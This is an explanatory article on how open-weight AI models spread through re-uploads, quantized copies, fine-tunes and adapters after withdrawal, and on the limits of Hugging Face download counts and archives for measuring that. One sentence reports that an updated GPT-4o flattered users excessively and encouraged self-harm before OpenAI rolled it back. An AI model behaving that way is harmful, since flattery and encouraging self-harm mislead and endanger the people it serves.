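# Download statistics and derivative counts after open-weight model withdrawals

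## How open-weight models are published, copied and withdrawn

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Sometimes the developer or the hosting platform later withdraws a model. This stops downloads from the original source but doesn't remove the copies people already have, and nobody keeps a register of those copies. Researchers have to estimate how available the model remains from the download counts, re-uploaded copies and modified versions that are publicly visible on hosting platforms.

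### Weights and the platforms that serve them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. After training, they hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight releases, puts them at the centre of the debate about openness. They are stored on disk as one or more very large files.

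Those files do not run by themselves. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, requires only that the public can download the parameters. The stricter definition is more useful after a withdrawal, since a person who saved the weights but not the tokenizer may be unable to run the model.

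Much of the public data on copies comes from Hugging Face, a company whose site, the Hub, hosts over three million models. Each model has a repository, which is both a web page and a file store. The repository records versions with Git, the tool programmers use to track changes in source code. Git handles files of many gigabytes poorly, so the repository holds small pointer files in their place, as Hugging Face's *Xet* documentation explains, and the platform stores the data separately. When a user's program requests a model, the platform confirms that the user may read the repository and then sends the data, as Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* guide describes.

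That permission check happens only at download. The files are then stored in a cache, a folder on the user's disk, and the software does not delete them, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* guide. If the developer publishes a new version and the user downloads it, the old version stays on the disk until the user deletes it. Organisations can also share one set of files across a cluster of machines, and Hugging Face's *Using pre downloaded model weights* page gives instructions for this. Loading a model from a local disk requires no contact with its original repository, so it still works after the repository is closed.

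A company can withdraw a model completely if it runs the model only on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million monthly downloads (a count of file requests, not people). *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, the providers had shut down every closed model used in 1,348 of those papers, so no one could re-run the experiments through an official interface. A research group that had downloaded its models could still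 run them.

### Re-uploads and derivatives

The simplest kind of copy is a re-upload, in which someone other than the developer publishes the weights unchanged. If the re-upload includes the tokenizer and configuration files, the copy runs just as the original did.

A quantized copy stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can be small enough to run on a good laptop instead of a data-centre processor. The copy runs without the original files, though rounding the weights can change its output somewhat. Hugging Face's software can also quantize a full-size model to 8 or 4 bits as it loads. The smaller version then exists only in the memory of the user's computer, and no new repository is created.

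A fine-tune is a model made by further training an existing model, called its base model, on new data. A fine-tune that includes its full weights runs without the base model.

An adapter cannot run without its base model. To make one, a developer freezes the base and trains a small set of additional weights, which are saved without the base. In an example in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the adapter for a 350-million-parameter model takes up 6.3 megabytes, roughly a hundredth of what the base needs at 16 bits per parameter. When a user loads an adapter, the software reads the base model's name or location from a configuration file, loads that model, and then attaches the adapter, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide. If the base model's developer has withdrawn it, only people who kept a copy or can find a re-upload can use the adapter.

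The maker of an adapter can avoid this dependence by folding the adapter into the base model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA adapter* tutorial explains that the combined model takes gigabytes and loads like any other, while the adapter takes megabytes and needs the base. The tutorial calls the combined version "merged", but a merge more commonly means a model made by combining the weights of two or more separate models. Such a model also runs without its source models.

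A model's derivatives are its quantized copies, fine-tunes, adapters and merges, and they preserve very different amounts of the original. A re-upload is the withdrawn model itself, and a quantized copy is close to it. A fine-tune may behave quite differently from its base, especially if its maker set out to change the base's behaviour, and a merge also contains weights from other models. An adapter does not work without the missing base, so a researcher who adds adapters and re-uploads into a single total of "surviving copies" treats an adapter as equal to a full replacement.

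### Forms of withdrawal

The owner of a Hugging Face repository can delete it, make it private, restrict who may download from it, or rename it. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* guide covers these four actions. The owner can also change the licence and leave every file in place. Hugging Face can also disable a repository.

| Action | What an outsider finds | New downloads from the repository |
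|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A "not found" error | None, permanently |
| Making it private | A "not found" error; no entry in search results | None for outsiders, unless the owner reopens it |
| Restricting access | The page, with a refusal for unapproved users | Approved users only |
| Disabling | The page, with a notice and sometimes a reason | None while the block lasts |
| Renaming or transfer | The same files under a new name | Continue at the new address |
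| Licence change | The same files with different terms | Continue |

An owner can make a private repository public again at any time but cannot undo a deletion. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened, so they cannot know whether the withdrawal is permanent. Visitors to a private repository see the message "404 - Repo not found", according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* page. Hugging Face's *Utilities* reference lists a single error that programs receive for both private repositories and names that do not exist, including misspelt ones. A researcher who logs this error can therefore conclude that a repository is no longer public under that name only if the name used to work.

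Hugging Face lets owners restrict access to a model, which it calls gating. The page stays visible, but anyone who wants the files must share a username and email address with the owner. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the owner can review requests individually or have the platform approve them automatically, and can later revoke a user's access. Meta requires applicants for its Llama models to accept a licence and then reviews their information, which can take a few days according to its *Hugging Face* page. How far gating amounts to withdrawal therefore depends on the owner. A model with automatic approval is still easy for new users to get, so it has hardly been withdrawn. An owner who starts reviewing requests by hand and approves none has effectively withdrawn the model. Many models are gated from the day of release, so they have no earlier open period for comparison.

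A script that checks for missing repositories will also list gated models as missing unless it handles the two cases separately. Hugging Face defined its "gated" error as a subtype of its "not found" error to keep older programs working, so code that catches "not found" errors also catches "gated" ones.

Disabling a model leaves more information visible to outsiders than other ways of withdrawing it. Hugging Face's *Access to this model has been disabled* carries a notice that the repository broke the platform's terms of service and content guidelines, but still shows the uploader's description, including a warning that the model gives false answers to some prompts. Hugging Face's *azharmobinok/image2text* gives the reason as "Gated model without any content" and still displays the model's name and its single like. Programs receive a distinct error with the message that access to the resource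 is disabled. A comment in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.errors* attributes the disabling to the repository's author. That fits poorly with a notice about broken platform rules, so the notice on the page is better evidence than the error of who disabled the repository.

An owner can also remove a single file or version. The repository still appears intact, and only requests for that file or version fail, with a different error. Checking only whether the page exists would therefore miss the removal of the weights.

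A renamed repository can be mistaken for a withdrawn one. Owners can rename a repository within their own account and, with the right permissions, move it to an organisation or between organisations. Hugging Face's settings page lists the permitted moves but does not specify whether the old address forwards to the new one, so searching for the same files under another name can help avoid recording a renamed repository as withdrawn.

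Changing a model's licence doesn't stop people from downloading the files, though some organisations that take licences seriously may stop using the model. More often, the new terms come with the next release. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, raises the possibility that a developer will put later versions under stricter terms or not publish them at all, and notes that an organisation can go on using and training the version it already has. If downloads of a model fall after its terms change, the fall reflects people's choices, since the files were still available.

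### Three meanings of access

"Access to a model" can refer to three quantities, and a withdrawal affects each differently. New acquisitions are the rate at which people without the model obtain it. Existing holdings are the number of parties that have a usable copy at a given time. Hosted use is the use of a model on someone else's servers, without downloading it.

The first two are linked the way a tap is linked to a bath:

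holdings next week = holdings this week + new acquisitions − parties that lose or delete their copies

Withdrawing a model slows new acquisitions but does not affect deletions, because the developer cannot make anyone delete a file. Suppose that 10,000 parties hold a model, that 500 more obtain it each week from the developer's repository, and that 25 a week delete their copies. The developer then deletes the repository, and the only remaining source is a re-upload that supplies 25 new parties a week. New acquisitions have fallen by 95%, but holdings stay at 10,000 because each week's arrivals replace the parties who delete their copies. The withdrawal could accurately be described as cutting access by 95% or as leaving it unchanged, so a claim about access is of little use unless it specifies whether it refers to new acquisitions or holdings.

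How far acquisitions fall after a withdrawal depends on how determined people are to find the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, removal from platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has rehosted or stored. Casper and colleagues likewise accept that ending distribution can make a model much less accessible, but add that no reliable method exists to stop people using and sharing the copies they have. Advance notice of a withdrawal also gives people time to download copies. After the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models depicting real people, its users organised to download the models and put them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual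 AI Models of Real People*.

The copies of a model that people hold are much harder to observe than downloads. A platform can log each download, but Tse and colleagues point out that once people have the weights, the developer has no central point from which to see how they use, adapt or redistribute them.

A hosted model may or may not keep running after a withdrawal, depending on where the host keeps its files. The cloud provider Exoscale lets customers import a model from Hugging Face and, according to its *Deploy gated model* guide, then runs the service from its own stored copy. Such a service would keep running if the source repository closed, and one download could be serving any number of people. Hugging Face's own hosted service behaves differently. A message on the disabled image2text page states that the service is unavailable because the repository is disabled.

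Hosts also drop models quickly, for their own reasons. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ran its measurements through a hosted service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models it named were gone from the service. If a host drops an open-weight model, people who relied on the service lose that access, but anyone with the hardware to run the model can still download the files from the developer's repository.

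## What a download count records

The download count on a model's Hugging Face page is the closest public measure of new acquisitions. It counts requests for certain files, so a single person can add thousands to the count, and it's also possible to download the whole model without adding to it. What a rise or fall means therefore depends on which requests Hugging Face counts.

### Which requests Hugging Face counts

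A repository for a large model can hold dozens of files, because developers split big weights into pieces and may publish them in several formats. Counting every file would record one person's download as dozens. According to *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face avoids this by counting requests only for a few chosen files in each repository, called query files. It counts the requests on its own servers as they send files out. The user's software sends no reports back, so the count doesn't show what people do with a model after downloading it.

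The default query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture. Requests for config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml also count. When a program loads a model, it requests config.json, which adds one to the count. It then requests the weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, but this request isn't counted. Most software needs both, so counting requests for config.json usually gives the right number of model downloads. But this method misses anyone who fetches only the weights, and it records a full download when a program reads only config.json.

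Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which ask for a file's contents, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details such as the file's size. A program that already has the model can therefore add a download by sending a HEAD request to check for a newer version, without receiving any of the file's contents. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, defines a download as any request to the service that hosts model files. This definition is broader than Hugging Face's rule, and it would not explain why some models show zero downloads even though people download them.

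Those zeros often come from the rules for particular software libraries. A library's developers can replace the default query files with their own, and Hugging Face publishes the code that sets these exceptions. For NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building speech and language models, every file ending in .nemo counts. A repository under the wrong rule can record no downloads. In the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a publisher reported that two models had stayed at zero since July, although both repositories contained config.json and the loading script fetched it. Hugging Face's support staff helped find the cause, and the count appeared once the publisher removed the tag "colpali" from the models. The tag had most likely placed them under a library rule that counted a different file.

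Another publisher, in *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, found that neither of the two methods people used to download a model increased its download count. The publisher then added a config.yaml file unrelated to the model, and requests for that file did count. A count of zero on a withdrawn model's page is therefore poor evidence that nobody downloaded it.

Hugging Face counts downloads of GGUF files differently. GGUF is a popular format for running models on personal computers, and each file normally contains everything the software needs. Uploaders often put several quantized copies of a model in one repository, one for each level of precision. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so a user who downloads one file adds one download and a user who clones the repository (copies all of it) adds one for each file. The company accepts this double counting because most people download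 a single file. The counts for a developer's original model and someone else's GGUF version can therefore measure different things, since the first is based on requests for a configuration file and the second on requests for the weights.

Image models need a special filter because people download them in two ways. Some use Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, which reads an index file called model_index.json and then loads the model's components from subfolders. Others use graphical programs and download a single weights file by hand from the repository's top folder. The filter counts requests for the index file and for weights files in the top folder but ignores weights in subfolders, so either method normally counts as one download. Cloning a repository with an index file and two weights files in its top folder would add three.

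These rules date from at least October 2024. A contributor to *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a Hugging Face forum thread, described the same rules in June 2026. A library can still change its own exceptions, which could shift the counts of every model that uses it.

### The 30-day count and the all-time count

Hugging Face publishes two download counts for each model. The one on the model's page covers the last 30 days. The other, which programs can request through the platform's data interface, covers all downloads since the repository was created. The two are easy to confuse because the 30-day count is named simply "downloads" in that interface. In *Model download statistics*, an academic collecting daily figures asked why the total for Whisper small, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, had fallen overnight in March 2025. Another user explained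 that the figure covered only the last 30 days, so it falls whenever a busy day drops out of the window.

The two counts change from day to day in different ways:

change in 30-day count = today's downloads − downloads on the day that leaves the window

change in all-time count = today's downloads + any revision of earlier days

Suppose a model gets 300 downloads a day, and its owner then refuses all new users but leaves the page up. If refused requests do not count, downloads stop at once, but the 30-day count falls gradually, from 9,000 on the day of the closure to 6,000 ten days later and zero after a month. Someone who checked it after ten days might conclude that the withdrawal had cut downloads by a third. The all-time count stops rising on the day of the closure, so it is much better for dating a change.

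The public interface supplies only the current all-time count. A daily series is available only if somebody saved that count every day, starting before anyone knew that the model would disappear. Archived download histories provide such a series for some models. Studies also differ in which count they use. Lambert and Brand take daily snapshots of the all-time total, whereas *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the 30-day count to study which features popular models share. A 30-day figure from one study and an all-time figure from another can differ enormously for the same model even when both are correct.

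### Three holders, 6,013 downloads

Three hypothetical parties obtain the same model in the same month. A laboratory downloads it once from the developer's repository and shares the files among 500 machines. A software company runs an automated test that loads the model from that repository 200 times a day for 30 days, each time on a machine with no saved files. A hobbyist clones a repository that holds the model as 12 GGUF files. The table shows how many downloads each party adds under Hugging Face's public rule and under two stricter ones.

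| Holder | Machines with the model | Public count | At most one per user per day | At most one per user in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated test | 1 at a time | 6,000 | 30 | 1 |
| Hobbyist | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 6,013 | 32 | 3 |

The automated test accounts for 99.8% of the public count. If the company's engineers downloaded the model once to their own server and had the test load it from there, the monthly count would drop from 6,013 to 14, although all three parties would still have the model. If the laboratory had never downloaded the model, the count would be 6,012, and 500 fewer machines could run it.

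The 6,000 figure assumes that each load produces exactly one counted request. A test machine that keeps its files between runs may produce far fewer counted requests. An answer in the forum thread about zero counts says that saved files prevent repeat downloads, but they lower the count only if the software doesn't contact the repository to check them, since HEAD requests count. In an older thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model showed about 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at the page. Hugging Face staff replied that every load with the company's standard loading command raised the counter, and that the platform's hosted demonstration used that command. They offered to look into excluding such loads.

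Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one internet address requests within five minutes count as a single download. Under that rule, the hobbyist's 12 downloads would count as one if all the requests fell within five minutes. The automated test's count would barely change, because 200 evenly spaced loads a day are 7.2 minutes apart, too far apart to be combined.

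The daily limit in the table comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day. The limit removes most of the repetition, but 30 of the 32 remaining downloads still come from the automated test. The laboratory's other 499 machines never contacted Hugging Face, so no rule for counting download requests can include them.

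### Repetition in the real totals

Across the platform, repeat requests seem to make up the great majority of the public count. Longpre and colleagues found 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, after applying the daily limit and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The roughly 851,000 models they kept accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community article from October 2025, used raw counts and reported about 36.5 billion downloads for 50 publishers, or 80.22% of the platform's total. That implies roughly 45 billion downloads overall, about twenty times the figure from the internal logs. The two months between the studies can't explain the gap.

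Dividing a particular model's public count by twenty does not give its number of users, because twenty is an average over models that people use in very different ways, and even the lower total counts the same person again on each new day.

Some of the repeated downloads come from software that nobody has updated. Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of raw downloads, which they attribute to old automated programs that load models without using them for anything. Their example is vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, whose developers' automated tests keep downloading a small Meta model called OPT-125M. To reduce this effect in their popularity rankings, they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. That cutoff is sensible for rankings but useless for studying the withdrawal of an older model, because it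 would discard every download around the withdrawal date.

Public download counts also include repeat downloads by the same user, some of them made to inflate the number (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025). From outside, deliberate inflation is hard to tell apart from a busy automated test or a fault. The developer of the MathBERT model saw its 30-day count jump from a little over 100 to 8,237 in the summer of 2021 and then to 31,370, and suspected an error (*Spikes on downloads of my model on the huggingface hub*). Nobody in the thread found the reason. More recently, llama-anon asked in *Report* whether a counter had malfunctioned when one model showed 758 million downloads in a month, about a third of the total that Longpre and colleagues counted over five years for all 851,000 models in their study.

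Likes offer a partial check on download counts because a person has to give them by hand. Wu and colleagues compared the two measures for 66,909 models and found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. They note that downloads also include automated retrievals, which could explain the weak agreement, but so could the different periods covered. Likes accumulate over a model's lifetime while their download figures cover one month, so an old favourite that people no longer use would have many likes and few downloads. They also dropped every model with fewer than two likes from an original sample of 967,002.

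Lambert and Brand report that all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends, even though automated tests and bots inflate the counts and a large deployment may appear as a single download. This supports their use of downloads to compare countries and large model families, but it is weaker evidence about one model at one moment. Their own figures include a clear exception. Meta's share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, which means that Llama had dropped out of the ten most used open models, the only ones the data cover each month. Yet downloads of Meta's Llama models rose by about 152 million between September 2025 and March 2026.

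### Falling totals in June and October 2026

An all-time count ought never to fall, because a download that has happened can't be undone. In June 2026 several did. The author of *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, who runs a program that saves the counts of popular models every day, posted these figures:

| Model | 8 June | 9 June | 13 June | Change, 8–13 June |
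|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 19,329,213 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 11,018,594 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 6,288,488 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

The owners had not deleted or renamed any of these repositories. Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue the team was working on, but didn't give a cause. "Known issue" suggests a fault more than a deliberate correction. However, another contributor to the thread listed several explanations that would look the same from outside, including the removal of bot traffic, a change of query files and an error in the system that adds up the figures.

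If the counters were still adding new downloads during those five days, they lost more than the table shows. Qwen3.5-4B's drop of 1.7 million is the net change after any new downloads were counted.

The timing of the losses also differed between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more in the first day than in the following four, while most of the fall for Qwen3.5-4B came after 9 June. A researcher studying a model withdrawn that week could tell from the falling totals of other popular models that something had gone wrong with the counting. But because those losses ranged from 3.6% to 10.4%, the researcher could not use them to work out how much to add back to the withdrawn model's total.

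The contributor who listed the possible causes recommended recording a negative daily change as a revision of the counter and leaving that day's downloads blank, instead of entering a negative number or a zero. This is better than ignoring the revision, but it catches only revisions larger than the day's new downloads. If a model normally gains 100,000 downloads a day and Hugging Face removes 60,000 old ones one day, the total still rises by 40,000, and a chart of daily downloads shows a 60% fall.

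In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, reported that download counts for many top models had dropped by about 30%, and he suspected a change in how Hugging Face counts. His suspicion is reasonable because many separate models are unlikely to lose that much traffic at once for unrelated reasons. A model withdrawn in the same weeks would have shown a similar drop even if demand for it had not changed.

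In June 2025, according to the same forum thread, Hugging Face staff said that a bug had interfered with updates to both the 30-day and all-time download counts. If a model were withdrawn during such a period, a flat all-time count would be weak evidence that downloads had ended, because the count could also be flat if it had stopped updating.

### Why Hugging Face calls the counts noisy

In March 2026, Hugging Face's group for outside researchers published yjernite's *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, which argues that there is no single "true download count". The count depends on how the platform treats HEAD and GET requests and files already saved on a user's computer. It also depends on the download tool, because different tools query the storage system differently. Repeat users are hard to recognise because virtual machines may change their IP address and VPNs hide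 the user's own. Hugging Face also identifies some downloads as spam and may remove them before or after counting them.

The post adds that downloads are counted differently for repositories with unusual contents, such as those that package an adapter with its base model or hold several quantized copies. Both are common ways of republishing a model, so download counts for unofficial copies may be even harder to interpret than the original's.

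The post advises researchers to treat the count as a noisy variable and account for its variability when presenting results. Calling the count noisy slightly understates the problem. Averaging over more days or more models reduces random noise, but much of the error in download counts runs in one direction for any given model. An automated test raises the count every day and a shared copy in a laboratory lowers it every day, so averaging over more days doesn't remove this error. A retroactive removal of spam can change the counts of many models at once, in which case averaging over more models doesn't remove the error either.

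On its page for researchers, Hugging Face calls download counts "useful but imperfect". It considers them suitable for broad trends over time and relative comparisons between resources, but less reliable for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. By that standard, a researcher can use them to check whether requests for a model fell after its owner restricted access, as long as the fall is large and requests for other models didn't fall too. The public count is not suited to measuring how many people obtained the model before the restriction, because that requires an absolute number.

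### What publishers can see and could disclose

The organisation that publishes a model can get much better data than the public. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, organisations on a paid Team or Enterprise plan can export a file with the number of downloads of each of their models on each day. The sample records for CodeBERTa-small-v1, a small model for computer code, show four downloads on 22 January 2021, seven the next day and two the day after. The publisher can therefore see a model's download history without having saved snapshots. However, Hugging Face does not remove repeat downloads by the same user from these figures, so the daily records in the example of the three holders would still add up to 6,013.

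The second level, an optional extra on the more expensive Enterprise Plus plan, is a log with one line for each request. Each line gives the time, repository, request type and server response code, along with the country, the region or city, and the software that made the request. It also includes an irreversibly scrambled version of the user's identity, or of the internet address if the user had not logged in, so the publisher can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. With this log, a publisher could exclude HEAD requests, identify a test program that calls every few minutes, and count the distinct users who remain.

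| | Public | Publisher's daily records | Publisher's request log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | 30-day and all-time | All-time and daily | The publisher calculates them |
| Daily history | Only if somebody saved it | Yes | Yes, from individual requests |
| Repeat users | Not separable | Not separable | Separable, with errors |
| GET and HEAD requests | Combined | Combined | Separate |
| Country and software | No | No | Yes |

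A developer that withdraws a model could therefore easily publish its daily downloads from release to closure and mark the day it announced the withdrawal, which would show whether people rushed to download the model before it closed. With the request log, the developer could add the number of distinct users over the model's lifetime and a breakdown by country, without identifying anybody. The owner of a gated model could also state how many accounts it had approved. Developers would need to plan ahead, because Hugging Face has to set up the log export individually for each customer. An owner who intends to delete a repository would do well to save the daily records first.

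Other software archives already publish figures of this kind. Bioconductor, which distributes software for analysing biological data, shows the number of distinct internet addresses next to the number of downloads. Bioconductor's *Download stats for annotation package scAnnotatR.models* (2024) records 497 downloads from 18 addresses in June 2024 and 21 downloads from 20 addresses in September. Downloads fell by 96% while the number of addresses rose by two, so the download count alone would be a misleading measure of how many users the package had lost.

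The same page shows why a developer should count distinct users over a model's whole life instead of adding up monthly figures. Bioconductor's monthly address counts for January to October 2024 sum to 170, but it recorded only 129 distinct addresses in that period because some appeared in more than one month.

The number of distinct internet addresses in the request log can understate or overstate the number of people, because an entire university may share one address and one person may use several. The log, as Hugging Face describes it, also does not record file names or the amount of data sent. A publisher could use it to count the users who requested something from the repository, but could not confirm from the log alone that any of them had received a complete set of weights.

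## Comparing downloads before and after a withdrawal

When an owner deletes a repository, its download counts disappear with it, so any study of the withdrawal depends on figures that somebody saved earlier. Even a complete series of counts does not show the withdrawal's effect by itself, because downloads of most models would have changed over the same weeks anyway. The useful comparison is between downloads of surviving copies and the downloads the model would have received if it had stayed up.

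### Archived download histories

The longest series comes from Hugging Face's internal logs. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at the company, used them to build weekly totals from June 2020 to August 2025, though a summary table in their appendix stops at July. After they applied the daily limit per user and the 200-download minimum, about 851,000 of the platform's 1.88 million models remained. They then looked more closely at the 200 most downloaded models of each of 265 weeks. The resulting 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Paid annotators recorded details such as each model's base model.

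The data from Longpre and colleagues are nearly useless for studying withdrawals because they cover only models that were public when the team collected the data. A model that its owner had deleted, renamed or made private by then is missing from the whole series, including the years when anyone could download it. The team acknowledges this survivorship limitation. The data include gated models but record only their access status at collection, so they don't show when an owner gated a previously open model.

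The same gap affects derivatives. In some analyses, the team credits downloads of a derivative to the developer of its base model. If the base model is not on the list of public models, the team credits them to the derivative itself. Fine-tunes of a deleted model therefore look like independent models, and the attributed totals don't measure how much of the deleted model's family survived.

The released data differ from those in the paper. Longpre and colleagues promised the complete history from June 2020 in the paper's abstract and repeated those dates in an early description of the dataset. Their corrected description lists weekly downloads from February 2025 onwards, compiled from public snapshots. Public counts include the repeat downloads that the internal series mostly leaves out, so a researcher who joined the two would see a large jump where they meet.

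Hugging Face's displayed table for this release has each model's all-time download count on a series of dates from 26 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, and a later version has at least one row from 14 March 2026. The displayed table covers only 643 authors and no model created after 11 July 2025, so it would not include a model released that autumn and withdrawn a month later. A model already in the table that vanished in December 2025 might still have a usable series up to its last snapshot, although the description doesn't cover how the team treats such cases.

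It may be possible to trace renamed repositories there, because each row has an identifier as well as a name. In one row, the repository's address begins with "docling-project" but the listed author is "ds4sd". A move between accounts would explain the mismatch.

The most promising public source for withdrawn models is hub-stats, a list of everything on the Hugging Face platform. Hugging Face recommends it to researchers and describes it as daily snapshots. The current list of models is a single 462-megabyte file, according to the *hub-stats* page. Each update replaces that file, but the version-control system keeps the old ones. A script on Hugging Face goes back through these versions and saves one for each week. Each version lists the models that were public at the time, so a model deleted in June should still be in the file for May. A researcher could calculate the model's weekly downloads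 by subtracting each week's all-time download count from the next week's.

The script has two quirks that matter for dating a withdrawal. It labels each file with the first day of the week, but the file contains the last version saved that week, so the counts can be almost a week newer than the label. If nobody updated hub-stats during a week, the script saves the previous version again under the new date. A chart would show a week with no downloads followed by a week with about twice the usual number, and a model deleted during the gap would seem to have stayed up longer than it did. Checking for identical files in consecutive weeks would reveal these repeats.

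Older archives are coarser. *HFCommunity* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2024) describes a database of the platform's repositories with a new release every month. The program behind it can update the database by fetching only new data, but the paper doesn't explain what happens to a repository that has disappeared. If its row stays, a deleted model looks like one whose count has stopped rising. The database is also a poor choice for recent withdrawals. As of September 2025, the program's code had last changed in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

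Comparing one-off snapshots can help date a model's disappearance. Hugging Face's *huggingface-leaderboard* archive has a model list saved on 1 January 2025, and the Model Atlas dataset, also on Hugging Face, has 30-day and all-time download counts up to 11 March 2025. If both lists are complete, a model in the first but not the second was deleted, hidden or renamed between those dates.

Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save copies of pages at irregular times. A saved model page is good evidence that the model was public that day, and a later copy showing an error narrows down when access ended. Saved pages are much weaker evidence about downloads, because each shows only a 30-day count. Two copies saved three months apart leave most of the weeks between them uncovered.

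| Archive | Period | Interval | Deleted or renamed repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal download logs | June 2020 to August 2025 | Weekly | Missing from the whole series |
| Released weekly data | From February 2025 | Weekly | Treatment not documented; earlier rows may remain |
| Saved versions of hub-stats | From its first saved version | Daily | Should remain, under the old name, in earlier versions |
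| HFCommunity database | Code last changed in October 2024 | Monthly | Treatment not documented |
| Web archives | Varies by page | Irregular | Saved pages remain |

The published results cover downloads after one withdrawal, but not before it. Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in August 2024. Longpre and colleagues rank the most downloaded models among those created over the following year, and their list includes two repositories with that model's name. The names and dates suggest that both are re-uploads. The two repositories received 2.4% and 1.1% of all downloads of new models, together more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which topped the list.

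These shares show that people kept downloading the model in large numbers, but not whether downloads rose or fell, because the data omit the original repository. Even if it were included, the comparison would be distorted because the team counted only downloads in a repository's first year. The original was nearly two years old when Runway withdrew it, so its last months of downloads would not have counted, while downloads of the re-uploads did because those repositories had new creation dates. A chart drawn under this rule would show the model's share rising from zero after the withdrawal, regardless of how demand had changed.

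### Why a simple before-and-after difference misleads

Interest in most models fades within weeks. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024, including the comments and proposed changes users had posted on their pages. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed changes. Activity on those models lasted 43.49 days on average, counting bots and stray late comments.

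The team took models with at least 100 days of activity and aligned them by the week of the first post to see how interest typically changed. Both comments and contributors peaked early, fell steeply for about 50 days and then stayed low. The true decline is probably steeper for most models, because the 100-day requirement excludes every model whose discussion ended sooner. Even models with more than 100 contributors consistently had moderate to strong downward trends.

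Downloads can continue after comments stop, however. Choksi and colleagues note that many comments came from people who were having trouble running a model. Such people have little reason to post again once it works, but their software may go on requesting the files for years. This persistence is visible in the internal logs. The sample of Longpre and colleagues has 200 places each week, or 53,000 over 265 weeks. Only 2,875 models filled those places, so each model appeared for an average of about 18 weeks. A few long-lasting models must account for much of that average, but it still suggests that downloads of popular models continue after discussion of them fades.

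The 50-day curve gives researchers good reason to expect a decline, but it estimates the speed poorly, so they have to estimate that from the withdrawn model's own downloads. This is hardest for a model withdrawn soon after release, because its downloads may be changing fast and there are few weeks of data to fit.

People also leave older models when new ones come out. Choksi and colleagues followed discussion of models for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, and found that the same community moved on with each release. A developer may well withdraw an old model when it publishes a better one. If both happen in the same week, both can reduce downloads of the old model, and download counts alone can't separate the two effects. A successor released two months earlier is less of a problem because its effect is already part of the trend before the withdrawal.

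News of a withdrawal can raise downloads before the model is removed. Suppose a model gets 10,000 downloads a week, and its owner gives a week's notice before deleting it. People rush to save copies, raising downloads to 15,000 that week. After the deletion, re-uploads get 2,500 downloads a week. That is an 83% drop from the final week, but a 75% drop from a normal week. The rush also lowers later downloads, because some of those people would otherwise have downloaded the model in the following weeks. The baseline should therefore end when the withdrawal first becomes public, rather than when the model is removed. The results should still include the extra downloads, as a sign that the number of saved copies may have grown just before new downloads fell.

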